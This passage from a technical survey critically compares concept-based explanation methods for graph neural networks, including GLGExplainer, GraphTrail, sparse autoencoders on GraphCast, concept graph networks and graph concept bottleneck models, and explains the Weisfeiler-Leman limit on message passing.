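| BAMultiShapes | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| MUTAG | – | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
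| NCI1 | – | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

They attribute part of the gap on Mutagenicity to PGExplainer's code, which leaves out training molecules that lack NO₂ and NH₂. A local explainer trained only on molecules with these groups will tend to highlight them. For the other datasets, they couldn't reproduce the original local explanations, and the GLGExplainer team didn't answer their email. The rerun shows that GLGExplainer depends heavily on the local explainer's setup. It doesn't show that the original scores were wrong, because it comes from a competing team that trained its own networks.

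The column with drawn subgraphs matters more for a reviewer. GLGExplainer computes its formula over prototypes, but a person sees only one example subgraph for each. When Armgaan and colleagues checked whether graphs contained those exact subgraphs, fidelity fell on every dataset. The subgraphs grouped under each prototype were too varied for one example to represent them. In one run on MUTAG, five randomly chosen subgraphs from one group had four different structures.

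A similar criticism applies to GraphTrail. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached 66% fidelity on Mutagenicity, although none of the subgraphs it displayed was chemically valid or matched anything in the data. This is odd, because GraphTrail is supposed to replace each tree with the most common neighbourhood that produces it, which should occur in the data. Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to mismatches between the atoms and the structure. They propose calculating fidelity from the final explanation the user sees, which seems right whatever the cause here. Their method, LogicXGNN, averages more than 20% higher on that measure than earlier methods.

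GraphTrail's drawings for Mutagenicity looked better in its own paper. Chemists have listed eight groups that together identify 75% of the mutagens in the dataset. Armgaan and colleagues matched six of them to GraphTrail's formula, but four is a safer count because two were only possible extensions of structures in the formula.

A high fidelity score can be misleading. On BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail's fidelity was 1.00 for one type of network, but that network's accuracy was only 0.5. The network had probably learned to give every graph the same class, in which case a formula that is always true would match it perfectly.

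### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does this with only a few features at a time from a large collection. Interpretability researchers had already used the technique on language models when *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied it to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather-forecasting GNN.

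GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 nodes and runs 16 layers of message passing on it. Each node embedding has 512 numbers. The autoencoder approximates an embedding v as

v̂ = Wα + b, where α = TopK( E(v − b) )

Each column of W is a feature, which is a direction in the embedding space. α lists how strongly each feature is present. E is a learned matrix that turns the embedding into a score for every feature, and b is a constant vector. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. For example, with k = 2, scores of (0.1, 2.0, 0.3, 0.7) become (0, 2.0, 0, 0.7). The autoencoder used for the main results had 4,096 features and k = 32.

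Training minimises

‖v − v̂‖ + (1/32) ‖(v − v̂) − ṽ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, ṽ approximates whatever v̂ missed, using features that have gone unused for a long time. Without this term, many features would never become active. MacMillan and Ouellette trained on embeddings from GraphCast's eighth layer, collected by running the model on 40 years of weather records at six-hour intervals.

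Some features followed the time of day or the season. Others corresponded to desert heating, rainforests or the tropical rain belt. Two tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year, although sea ice isn't among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model infers it from other variables, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Many things in the polar regions vary with the season, so the sea ice interpretation needs a causal test.

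For extreme weather they had a better check. An existing dataset marks where tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) occurred. They transferred the marks for 2019 to 2021 to GraphCast's mesh and, for each feature j, fitted the probability of a cyclone at node i:

p(i, j) = σ( a·α(i, j) + c )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a and c are fitted constants. Nodes without a cyclone outnumbered those with one by about 10,000 to 1, so the fitting gave both groups equal total weight.

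The best feature for cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 combines the share of flagged nodes that were correct with the share of cyclone nodes that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The autoencoder had the advantage of 4,096 features to choose from, compared with the layer's 512 neurons, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The feature also followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis.

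Neurons did much better on atmospheric rivers, where the best one scored 0.30. No feature worked for atmospheric blocking, in which a pressure system stalls and diverts the usual flow, and the highest score was 0.1. The method finds some concepts that meteorologists use and misses others, and a failed search doesn't show whether GraphCast lacks the concept or spreads it over several features.

MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. At each six-hour step over ten days of forecast time, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ and rebuilt the embeddings. They added back the part of each embedding that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, so that any difference in the forecast came from the feature. They used values of γ from −0.5 to 0.5.

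Raising the feature strengthened the storm and lowering it weakened the storm, with strength following the order of γ, while the path stayed roughly the same. At γ = 0.5 the storm grew uncontrollably, but for moderate changes, wind and pressure around the eye still balanced as physics requires. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

This is much stronger evidence than a match with labels, since it shows that the feature affects the forecast. It is less clear that "tropical cyclone" is the right name. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that such a feature may just detect strong rotation in the air, and amplifying that could plausibly produce a stronger storm too. They also note that later layers may correct a disturbed embedding, in which case the realistic winds would be due more to those layers than to the feature.

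Two further results are reasons for caution when interpreting features by eye. The researchers trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights, and its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, which came from the weather data rather than from anything the model had learned. In the trained model, some features simply marked differences in how mesh nodes are connected. GraphCast builds its mesh by repeatedly subdividing a 20-sided solid, so the oldest nodes have more and longer connections.

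### How the concepts compare

| Method | What a concept is | Concepts per node | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron formulas | A formula matched to one neuron | Several | The hand-written list of properties |
| GLGExplainer | A group of highlighted subgraphs | At most one | The local explainer and its threshold |
| GraphTrail | A computation tree | One, with the node as root | The sampled ranking, and the subgraph drawn for each tree |
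| Sparse autoencoder | A direction in the embedding space | Up to k | Imperfect reconstruction, and the number of features |

Suppose a carbon atom belongs to a ring and carries a nitro group. K-means assigns the atom to only one cluster, while neurons and sparse features can record both facts. GLGExplainer can't record both, because each atom belongs to at most one of the pieces it highlights. In GraphTrail, the atom's tree contains both the nitro group and nearby ring atoms, but the whole tree is a single concept, and an atom with slightly different surroundings has a different one.

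Choosing the number of features in an autoencoder poses the same difficulty as choosing k in k-means. MacMillan and Ouellette got their best cyclone scores with 2,048 or 4,096 features and lower scores with more features. They suspect that the larger autoencoders split the cyclone concept, perhaps into hurricanes and typhoons.

GLGExplainer has the most serious problem with inherited errors. Suppose the network relies on the nitro group, but PGExplainer highlights a side chain that happens to be common in mutagenic molecules. GLGExplainer would form a coherent group of side chains, and a formula based on it would agree with the network most of the time. Azzolin and colleagues suggest judging the local explanations by their fidelity. Low fidelity would be a warning, but in this case fidelity would be high even though the explanation was wrong.

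Even a formula with perfect fidelity may not describe how the network works. In Grid-House, "contains a grid and a house" would perfectly match the output of a network that only counts four-node cycles. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, which fit a separate model to the network's output. It adds that a true-or-false formula doesn't show how much each concept contributed. Such a formula also ignores how often a concept occurs, as Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge, so neither method could express the counting rule in STARS.

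### Rules written by language models

Methods that look for repeated subgraphs are poorly suited to large networks of people or documents. Subgraphs rarely repeat exactly when every node has hundreds of features, and a node may have thousands of others within two steps. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to describe groups of nodes in words.

GnnXemplar starts by choosing exemplars, which are nodes whose embeddings are among the nearest neighbours of many other nodes with the same predicted class. It picks them one at a time, always taking the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered.

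1. Sample some nodes that the exemplar represents and some that it doesn't.
2. Give the language model a summary of each node, with its features, the predicted classes of the nodes around it, and how far their features differ on average from the exemplar's.
3. Have the language model write a Python function that returns True for the first group and False for the second.
4. Run the function, return the cases it got wrong to the language model, and ask for a better version. Stop when the function is accurate enough or the attempts run out.
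5. Have the language model translate the function into plain English.

A node belongs to a class if it satisfies the rule of any exemplar for that class. Fidelity ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 across eight datasets. GLGExplainer and a neuron-based method scored between 0.22 and 0.56 where they produced a usable rule. They ran out of memory on the larger graphs. Both were built for classifying whole graphs, so this comparison mostly shows that they don't transfer well to single nodes in large networks. In a survey of 60 people, most preferred the written rules to drawings.

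One of the rules exposed a fault in the graph neural network. In a dataset of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class described users surrounded by other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues compared the true labels with the predictions and found that the neural network labelled the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too. They conclude that it had learned the wrong pattern for this class.

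The summaries include the network's own predictions for the surrounding nodes, which the network never receives as input. A rule such as "most neighbours are inactive" therefore relates some of the network's predictions to others. A reviewer can learn from it that the network labels whole neighbourhoods alike, but not which features of those users led to the label.

Translating the rule into English can introduce further errors. GnnXemplar tests the Python function against the network's predictions before translating it, so these errors wouldn't lower the fidelity score. A reviewer who plans to act on a rule should also read the code.

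## Networks that learn concepts during training

The methods described so far look for concepts in a trained network, but nothing in the training made the network use those concepts. For example, K-means might put the atoms of all nitro groups into one cluster while the readout depends on small differences between the embeddings inside that cluster. In 2022, Magister and colleagues criticized post-hoc methods in general for this reason, including their own GCExplainer. They proposed building concepts into the network so that it must compute its predictions from them.

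An intermediate approach keeps the post-hoc concepts and adds a classifier that people can read. Farace di Villaforesta and colleagues did this for their breast-cancer slides by combining GCExplainer with logic-explained networks, small classifiers that also give a formula for each class. Such a formula can show how the clusters relate to the classes, but the GNN itself is unchanged.

### Concept graph networks

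Magister and colleagues proposed the concept graph network, which starts with ordinary message-passing layers. The last of these layers gives each node m numbers, one per unit. A concept module then converts these numbers in four steps.

1. Apply softmax to each node's numbers, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1.
2. Divide each value by the highest value that the same unit has at any node.
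3. Write 1 for every result of at least 0.5 and 0 for the others. This gives the node a binary code.
4. Treat all nodes with the same code as examples of one concept.

If h(v, u) is the number that unit u has at node v, the first two steps are

s(v, u) = exp(h(v, u)) / Σⱼ exp(h(v, j))

q(v, u) = s(v, u) / maxᵥ s(v, u)

Gradient descent can work through both of these steps, so training shapes the concepts and the embeddings together.

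Magister and colleagues give the example of a node with the embedding [−1.2, 2.3]. Softmax gives about [0.03, 0.97], and the code is [0, 1]. For a second node, with the embedding [2.2, 1.8], softmax gives [0.60, 0.40] and the code is [1, 0]. The two nodes therefore belong to different concepts.

With m units there are up to 2^m codes, so ten units allow up to 1,024 concepts. Without the division in step 2 there would be far fewer, because softmax values add up to 1 and two units could both reach 0.5 only in an exact tie. The example skips this division. The table, which follows the most natural reading of the formula, includes it and adds a third node.

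| Embedding | After softmax | After division | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.2, 2.3] | [0.03, 0.97] | [0.05, 1.00] | [0, 1] |
| [2.2, 1.8] | [0.60, 0.40] | [1.00, 0.41] | [1, 0] |
| [1.0, 1.2] | [0.45, 0.55] | [0.75, 0.57] | [1, 1] |

One odd consequence is that a node's code can depend on which other nodes the network processes along with it.

The number of units sets the upper limit on concepts and still has to be chosen with care. For Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, Magister and colleagues reduced the last layer from 40 units to 10 because they were getting many very small clusters. Even then, one Mutagenicity concept had a single member, and they couldn't tell what it meant. A reviewer has nothing to compare such an example with, so it is hard to call it a concept.

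The readout is a logic-explained network, whose attention mechanism concentrates on a few units for each class, which keeps the formulas short. One formula for BA-Shapes puts a node in the "middle" class if it belongs to either of two concepts, a middle node with the attaching edge on the near side or one with that edge on the far side. On the synthetic datasets, the formulas averaged fewer than three terms and classified at least 90% of test nodes correctly. They were somewhat less accurate on the two real-world datasets, as were the networks themselves.

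This improves on post-hoc clustering because the prediction has to pass through the concept module. But the readout receives the values from step 2, not the binary codes. Two nodes with the values [0.51, 1.00] and [0.99, 1.00] have the same code, so a reviewer would see them as examples of one concept, but the readout can still treat them differently. The prediction may therefore depend on a difference within a concept, as it may with k-means, though the problem is less serious here.

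In graph classification, the network also loses information about concepts when it averages each unit's values over all the nodes and passes only the averages to the readout. A concept is a combination of unit values, and averaging each unit separately doesn't preserve the combinations. Suppose half the atoms in one molecule have the values [1, 1] and the other half have [0, 0], while in a second molecule half have [1, 0] and half have [0, 1]. Both molecules average to [0.5, 0.5], so the readout can't distinguish them, although they have no concept in common.

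Magister and colleagues found that concept graph networks were about as accurate as ordinary GNNs with the same layers, and about eight percentage points more accurate on Tree-Cycles. However, they chose the layer sizes and learning rates by testing concept graph networks, then used the same settings for the ordinary GNNs. Tuning the ordinary GNNs separately might well have narrowed the gap on Tree-Cycles. It still seems safe to conclude that the concept module doesn't reduce accuracy much on these datasets. This also held for most of the other layer types they tried on BA-Shapes and BA-Community.

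The work exists in several versions. *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) renamed the concept encoder module the Concept Distillation Module. *Human Interventions in Concept Graph Networks* puts more emphasis on letting people correct a concept by hand.

### Dividing a graph into parts

The Subgraph Concept Network, from April 2026, tries to avoid averaging over the whole graph. It works in five steps.

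1. Give each node a concept vector, as in a concept graph network.
2. Use these vectors to spread each node over a preset number of parts. A node might belong 90% to one part and 10% to another.
3. Run further message passing on each part separately, and pool the result into one concept vector per part.
4. Compute a single number from each of these vectors, called the part's importance score.
5. Predict the label from the importance scores alone.

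The readout takes the scores in a fixed order, so the parts have to be comparable between graphs. If a house were in part 1 of one graph and part 3 of the next, the meaning of a high first score would be harder for the readout to learn. An extra term in the training loss therefore rewards consistency between graphs. Other terms reward keeping connected nodes in the same part and penalize putting every node in one part.

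The network's designers compared its accuracy with that of two concept graph networks and GIP, a method that matches parts of a graph to learned prototypes. Both concept graph networks had a plain linear readout instead of the logic-explained one. One used mean pooling and the other used DiffPool, which learns to merge nodes into clusters. The figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs.

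| Dataset | Subgraph Concept Network | Concept graph network, mean pooling | Concept graph network, DiffPool | GIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid-House | 89.5 | 80.4 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| STARS | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| House-Colour | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Reddit-Binary | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 |

Grid-House is the only dataset with large differences between methods. Dividing the graph into parts should help there, because the label depends on a combination of motifs. The Subgraph Concept Network beat mean pooling by nine points, but the 95% confidence intervals just overlap. GIP solved the task perfectly, so the Subgraph Concept Network's remaining errors come from its design or training, not from difficulty in the data.

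High accuracy does not guarantee that a network has divided the graph into anything a reviewer could use. On STARS, DiffPool learned to count stars and was right 99.2% of the time, but it put all the nodes into the same cluster.

The importance scores have a misleading name. In one House-Colour graph, the part with the green house determines the label but had the lowest score, 0.03. The designers explain that nothing in training ties a high score to importance, so the part that matters most may score close to 0. This is reasonable, because a readout can respond as strongly to a low number as to a high one. But for a Reddit-Binary graph, they interpret higher scores for loosely connected parts as a sign that the model focuses on those parts. A high score can't show importance there if the most important part of another graph can score 0.03. Removing a part and checking whether the prediction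 changes would be a better test.

The boundaries between parts can also be less clear than they look in a drawing. A measure of how firmly nodes belong to their parts was 0.78 on Grid-House, where an even split over the four parts would give 0.25. On Mutagenicity it was only 0.25, where an even split over the ten parts would give 0.10. A chemist who saw each atom coloured by its main part would think the network divides the molecule more sharply than it does.

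### Concepts inside message passing

Both of these designs still begin with ordinary message passing, so a reviewer can see the concepts but not how the network computed them. Magister and Liò tried to make this stage interpretable too, by replacing the message-passing layer with their Concept Graph Convolution. Each node has a raw vector r(v) and a concept vector q(v), which the layer combines as follows.

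1. Mix the two vectors: h(v) = (1 − η) W r(v) + η W q(v).
2. Give each edge a weight: w(u, v) = (1 − γ) A(u, v) + γ α(u, v).
3. Add up the weighted vectors of the node and its neighbours: z(v) = Σᵤ w(u, v) h(u) + b.
4. Apply the normalised softmax from concept graph networks to z(v) to get the new concept vector.

W is a learned matrix and b is a learned constant vector. A(u, v) depends only on the structure of the graph. It equals 1/√(d(u) d(v)), where d counts a node's neighbours plus the node itself, which limits the influence of nodes with many neighbours. α(u, v) is an attention score that the layer computes from the concept vectors of the two nodes.

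The mixing weights η and γ are the main attraction for a reviewer. At η = 0 the layer uses only raw vectors, and at η = 1 it uses only concept vectors. Likewise, γ = 0 means that the edge weights come entirely from the graph's structure, and γ = 1 means that they come entirely from attention between concepts. Each layer learns its own values. Magister and Liò wanted the network to rely on concepts, so they added a penalty for moving away from 0.8:

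penalty = λ₁ Σ (η − 0.8)² + λ₂ Σ (γ − 0.8)²

The sums run over the layers, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

Despite the penalty, η stayed below 0.5 on four of the five node-classification datasets, though never much below 0.25. The graph-classification networks behaved similarly, except on Grid-House, where the network failed to learn the task. Magister and Liò suspect that training raised η there only because doing so reduced the penalty.

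On the node-classification datasets other than BA-Grid, γ stayed below 0.4 in most layers. On BA-Grid, it reached about 0.6 in the last layer. The low values make sense because the node labels depend mainly on structure. In graph classification, γ rose above 0.5 in the last layer on every dataset.

The low values of η suggest that the raw vectors held useful information that the concept vectors lacked. But η is only a rough guide to how much the layer relies on each kind of vector. Concept values lie between 0 and 1, while raw values can be much larger, so the raw vectors could dominate even at η = 0.5.

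Magister and Liò therefore also built a pure version that discards the raw vectors after the first layer. They compared both versions with a GCN, which weights neighbours by structure, and a GAT, which weights them by attention. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the eleven datasets.

| Dataset | Concept Graph Convolution | Pure version | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 47.1 |
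| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 | 50.6 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| House-Colour | 98.4 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 48.1 |

The pure version scored less than three points below the mixed version at worst, and 13 points above it on BA-Community. At least on these tasks, someone who wants an interpretable network has little reason to keep the raw vectors.

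The comparison with ordinary layers is less convincing. Magister and Liò write that their layer beat the GCN and the GAT on all the synthetic datasets, but in their own results the GCN was slightly ahead on BA-Community and House-Colour and clearly ahead on Grid-House. They also modified the GCN and the GAT by inserting the normalised softmax so that they could extract concepts from them, and this may have lowered the two networks' accuracy.

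Relational concept bottleneck models, an earlier design that passes messages between concepts, were more accurate on all five node-classification datasets. They reached 92.2% on BA-Community and at least 99.9% on the others. Magister and Liò object that these models received their inputs from two ordinary GCN layers, so their concepts came from a process nobody could interpret. The objection is fair, but it also means that using the more transparent layer reduces accuracy.

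A reviewer can follow a concept from layer to layer. In a STARS network, one first-layer concept consisted of nodes with exactly two neighbours. The second layer placed some of these nodes in a narrower concept consisting of nodes that connect the same two stars. All three drawn examples came from a single graph, so the pattern was rare and not a general rule about stars.

Another example shows that such a trace is easy to over-interpret. Magister and Liò looked at a node at the bottom of a BA-Shapes house in the second layer of the pure version. Its two neighbours in the house had attention scores of 0.48 and 0.34, while a neighbour in the base graph had 0.18. Because γ was 0.10 in this layer, attention added only 0.048, 0.034 and 0.018 to the three edge weights, although the scores look sensible given that the house determines the label. They therefore advise caution with the scores. They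 also acknowledge a wider dispute over whether attention explains anything, since quite different scores can lead to the same prediction.

All three neighbours in this example had the same binary code, including the one outside the house, but their attention scores differed. Those scores depend only on the concept vectors, so the vectors must have differed in ways that the shared code does not record, and the layer used those differences. This is the same weakness that concept graph networks have, here found in a trained network.

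Magister and Liò note that repeating the softmax at every layer may also lose information and weaken the training signal, although they saw no sign of this in their experiments. They did find that longer training could degrade the early concepts. On Tree-Cycles, the first layer's concepts became much worse at predicting the labels after about 1,500 epochs, while the network's accuracy kept rising. Xuanyuan and colleagues had seen something similar with single neurons.

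### Choosing the concepts in advance

Graph concept bottleneck models, introduced in March 2026, instead derive their concepts from the data before the GNN is trained. The GNN then learns to recognise these concepts.

1. Collect the subtree around every node in the dataset, at several heights. These are the same computation trees that GraphTrail uses.
2. Rank the subtrees by information gain and keep the best 64 at each height.
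3. Calculate how strongly each chosen subtree is present in each graph. These numbers are the concept labels.
4. Train a GNN to predict the concept labels, and a sparse linear layer to predict the class from the GNN's concept scores.

Information gain is the same measure as the mutual information in GNNExplainer, here applied to a subtree and the true class. Suppose a dataset has 50 mutagenic molecules and 50 harmless ones, so the class entropy is 1 bit. A subtree occurs in 40 of the mutagenic molecules and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 50 molecules that contain it, 80% are mutagenic, compared with 20% of the 50 that don't. The entropy within each group is 0.72 bits, so the information gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A subtree that occurs in every molecule would have a gain of zero.

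The GNN trains on a combined loss:

loss = λ × (error in the concept scores) + (error in the class)

A further penalty keeps the linear layer sparse. After training, the model no longer needs the concept labels, because the GNN predicts the scores from the graph.

The basic version calculates the concept labels from how often each subtree occurs. The other treats subtrees as words and graphs as sentences, and trains a small language model on them so that it can account for which subtrees tend to occur together.

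The linear layer gives each concept a weight for each class. On DHFR, a set of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit a particular enzyme, one concept had a weight of 0.384 for class 0 and −0.011 for class 1. Raising the concept's score by 1 therefore raises the score for class 0 by 0.395 relative to the score for class 1. The model's designers identified this concept as a purine ring in what they call a human evaluation.

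The name "purine ring" is more specific than the subtree. A subtree doesn't show whether two of its branches lead back to the same atom, so it can't always be used to distinguish a ring from a chain or from a ring of another size. The designers identified the ring by looking at where the subtree occurred in actual molecules. In other molecules, the same subtree could come from a different structure.

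This way of choosing concepts also wouldn't filter out the chemist's misleading side chain, which would have a high information gain and probably become a concept. But it would then appear in the list with its weight, where a chemist could object to it.

The version with the language model was the most accurate of a wide range of models on six of ten datasets, and second on two more. It reached 93.6% on MUTAG, 86.1% on DHFR and 82.8% on COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks. Its worst result relative to the other models was on PROTEINS, where it reached 76.8% and the best model reached 82.6%. The designers call this gap slight, but 5.8 percentage points seems larger than that.

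They also tested whether the concepts pick out known substructures. On two datasets of annotated molecules, they highlighted the atoms belonging to the two best concepts and measured the match with the annotations by AUC, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. The AUC was 91.2 for solubility and 83.6 for benzene rings, compared with 80.5 and 75.3 for the best alternative. But the two versions of the model had identical scores because they share the same selected concepts. The highlighting depends on the data and the selection rule, not on what the trained GNN does, so the scores are good evidence that information gain finds relevant substructures but don't show what the network computes.

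The most revealing experiment replaced the selected subtrees with random ones. The table gives the accuracy in percent. COX2 is another set of molecules, and IMDB-M contains networks of film actors in three genres.

| Version | MUTAG | COX2 | DHFR | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, with language model | 93.6 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 53.1 |
| Same model, random concepts | 92.5 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 53.0 |
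| Selected concepts, without language model | 93.5 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| Full model, GCN in place of its usual GNN | 87.7 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 52.2 |

Random concepts lowered accuracy on all four datasets, but by at most 1.1 points. The designers emphasise this drop and attribute it to many of the random concepts being useless for telling the classes apart. On MUTAG, 1.1 points is about two molecules, and accuracy varied by around four points between test folds. Changing the type of GNN lowered accuracy on the same dataset by 5.9 points. On COX2 and IMDB-M, random concepts with the language model did slightly better than carefully selected ones without it.

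At least two things could explain why random concepts work so well. First, subtrees overlap, so a subtree centred on a carbon atom may also show that a nitro group is nearby. A large random collection could then identify a molecule's class quite well, even if no single subtree means much. Second, the scores may stop measuring the concepts they are named after. The GNN learns from the class error as well as the concept error, so it can lower the total loss by shifting a concept's score slightly whenever that helps predict the class. The score for "purine ring" might then carry information about the rest of the molecule. The designers set the threshold for a valid match between predicted and actual concept labels at a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is low enough to allow plenty of such shifts.

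The model's accuracy can't show that it has learned the right concepts. A chemist given the random version would see weights that look just as exact, attached to different substructures, and the predictions would be nearly as good. The bottleneck guarantees only that the prediction is a weighted sum of the scores. To find out whether the purine score depends on a purine ring, someone would have to alter the ring in a molecule, changing as little else as possible, and check whether the score changes.

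## Showing a concept to a person as a subgraph

A cluster is a set of vectors, so a reviewer needs a picture of it. Magister and colleagues used the same kind of picture for GCExplainer and later for concept graph networks. It shows the five nodes closest to the cluster's centre, each with its n-hop neighbourhood, where the user chooses n. One colour marks the clustered nodes and another marks their neighbours.

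The subgraph resembles the neighborhood covered by message passing, which reaches one edge further with each layer. But it can include nodes that had no effect on the clustering, and even structure that the network cannot detect.

### How the picture changes with n

The table gives the number of nodes in a drawing for each position in a BA-Shapes house, again assuming that each base node has ten neighbours.

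| Clustered node | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Middle, attached | 5 | 15 | Up to 96 |
| Middle, far side | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Bottom, near side | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Bottom, far side | 3 | 5 | 6 |

At n = 1, the drawing for a bottom node shows a row of three nodes, and a reader would be unlikely to guess that the node belongs to a house. At n = 2, every drawing contains the whole house. The drawing for the far bottom node leaves out the edge to the base graph, so it shows only the house. At n = 3, most of the drawings include many base nodes. Magister and colleagues found their own three-hop drawings harder to interpret for this reason.

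They chose n to fit the expected motif, so it often differs from the number of layers. In their 2022 experiments, the BA-Shapes network had four layers but the drawings used n = 2, so they left out nodes that could have influenced the embedding. The Tree-Cycles network had three layers and the drawings used n = 4, so the outermost nodes could not have influenced the embedding.

### Nodes that made no difference

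Magister and colleagues acknowledge that the drawings may include nodes irrelevant to the concept. In *Everybody Needs a Little HELP*, Jürß, Magister and colleagues (2023) object that GCExplainer cannot show which part of a neighbourhood matters.

Nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group, has 14 atoms. At n = 4, the setting for Mutagenicity, a drawing centred on the nitrogen contains all of them except the hydrogen opposite the nitro group. If all five examples were nitro groups on carbon rings, a chemist couldn't tell whether the cluster represents the nitro group, the ring or the combination.

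A feature can appear in every drawing of a concept even if the network doesn't use it. One of GCExplainer's BA-Shapes concepts shows roofs together with the edge that attaches the house to the base graph, and Magister and colleagues conclude that this edge is important for predicting the roof. But every house has such an edge, and a two-hop drawing from the roof always reaches it, so it would appear whether or not the network used it.

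### A triangle and a six-node ring

The other problem is easiest to see when all nodes start with the same features. Suppose again that each node starts with a 1 and each layer adds the neighbours' values to the node's own.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any node in a triangle | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| Any node in a six-node ring | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |

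Neither more layers nor training helps. In both graphs, every node starts with the same vector and receives two messages computed from that vector. Whatever functions the layer has learned, they get the same inputs at every node and return the same output, so the next layer also starts from identical vectors.

A network with two layers can't detect a triangle, even though a node's two neighbours in a triangle are also neighbours of each other. Call the triangle's nodes A, B and C. In the second layer, A receives information that came from A and C through B, and from A and B through C. In a ring numbered 1 to 6, node 1 receives information that came from nodes 1 and 3 through node 2, and from nodes 1 and 5 through node 6. In both cases, information arrives along four paths. The vectors don't identify the nodes they came from, so the network can't detect that some of the information A receives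 in the second layer came from nodes that had already sent it information directly.

The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test, a 1968 procedure for checking whether two graphs have different structures, has the same limitation. Its basic version, 1-WL, works as follows.

1. Give every node the same colour, or a colour that represents its features.
2. Give two nodes of the same colour different new colours if they have different numbers of neighbours of any colour.
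3. Repeat until no more colours split, then count the nodes of each colour in both graphs.

Different counts prove that the graphs differ. Equal counts leave the question open.

After the first round of 1-WL, a node's colour shows how many neighbours it has. After the second, as *Pebble Games and Linear Equations* (2012) explains, it also shows how many neighbours each of those neighbours has. Two rounds are enough to separate the roof of an attached house from both bottom nodes. In a triangle or a six-node ring, every node has two neighbours, so all nodes keep the same colour. *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec* (2020) uses two separate triangles and one six-node ring as its example of graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish.

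Standard message passing can't do better than this test. Bahi states the limit for a network f and two graphs as

f(G₁) ≠ f(G₂) ⟹ WL(G₁) ≠ WL(G₂)

so whenever the network gives two graphs different representations, the test separates them too. Jürß and colleagues tried this in practice by training networks to tell whether a graph consisted of one ring or two. A standard network, a GCN, was right 53.5% of the time, about what it would get by always choosing the more common answer.

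### Why "triangle" is the wrong name

Suppose a dataset contains many separate triangles and no other rings. All five drawings for a cluster show a triangle, so a reviewer names the concept "triangle". The drawings are accurate and the name fits the dataset, but it misdescribes the network, because the embedding represents only a node with two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. If someone later adds a six-node ring to the data, its nodes will be in the same cluster.

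The house motif has the same problem. Two identical houses that are not attached to anything can be rewired by cutting the edge between the roof and the left middle node in each, then connecting each roof to the other house's left middle node. Every node still has the same kinds of neighbours, so its embedding doesn't change, but the two triangles have become a single six-node ring and neither house is left. BA-Shapes contains no such structures, so "house" is a safe name within that dataset, but this doesn't show that the network would recognise a house elsewhere.

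In Tree-Cycles, the name "six-node ring" describes more than the network can detect. After three layers of the simplified network, the ring node opposite the tree has a value of 27, the same as a node in a triangle or in the middle of a long chain. Layers that weight neighbours by their number of connections could detect a junction three edges away in both directions, but not that both paths lead to the same junction. The drawing at n = 4, however, shows a complete ring.

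### When the problem disappears

Suitable node features can remove the limit. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) points out that the limit assumes nodes have no identifying features, and that standard GNNs can easily take such features as input. If every node had its own number, a network could learn to detect when two paths lead to the same node.

Ordinary features don't help a GNN distinguish two structures if the features are the same in both. Cyclopropane is a ring of three carbon atoms and cyclohexane is a ring of six, but in both molecules every carbon is bonded to two carbons and two hydrogens. A standard GNN that receives only the elements and bonds gives all these carbons the same embedding. Adding ring size as a feature would distinguish the carbons of one molecule from those of the other.

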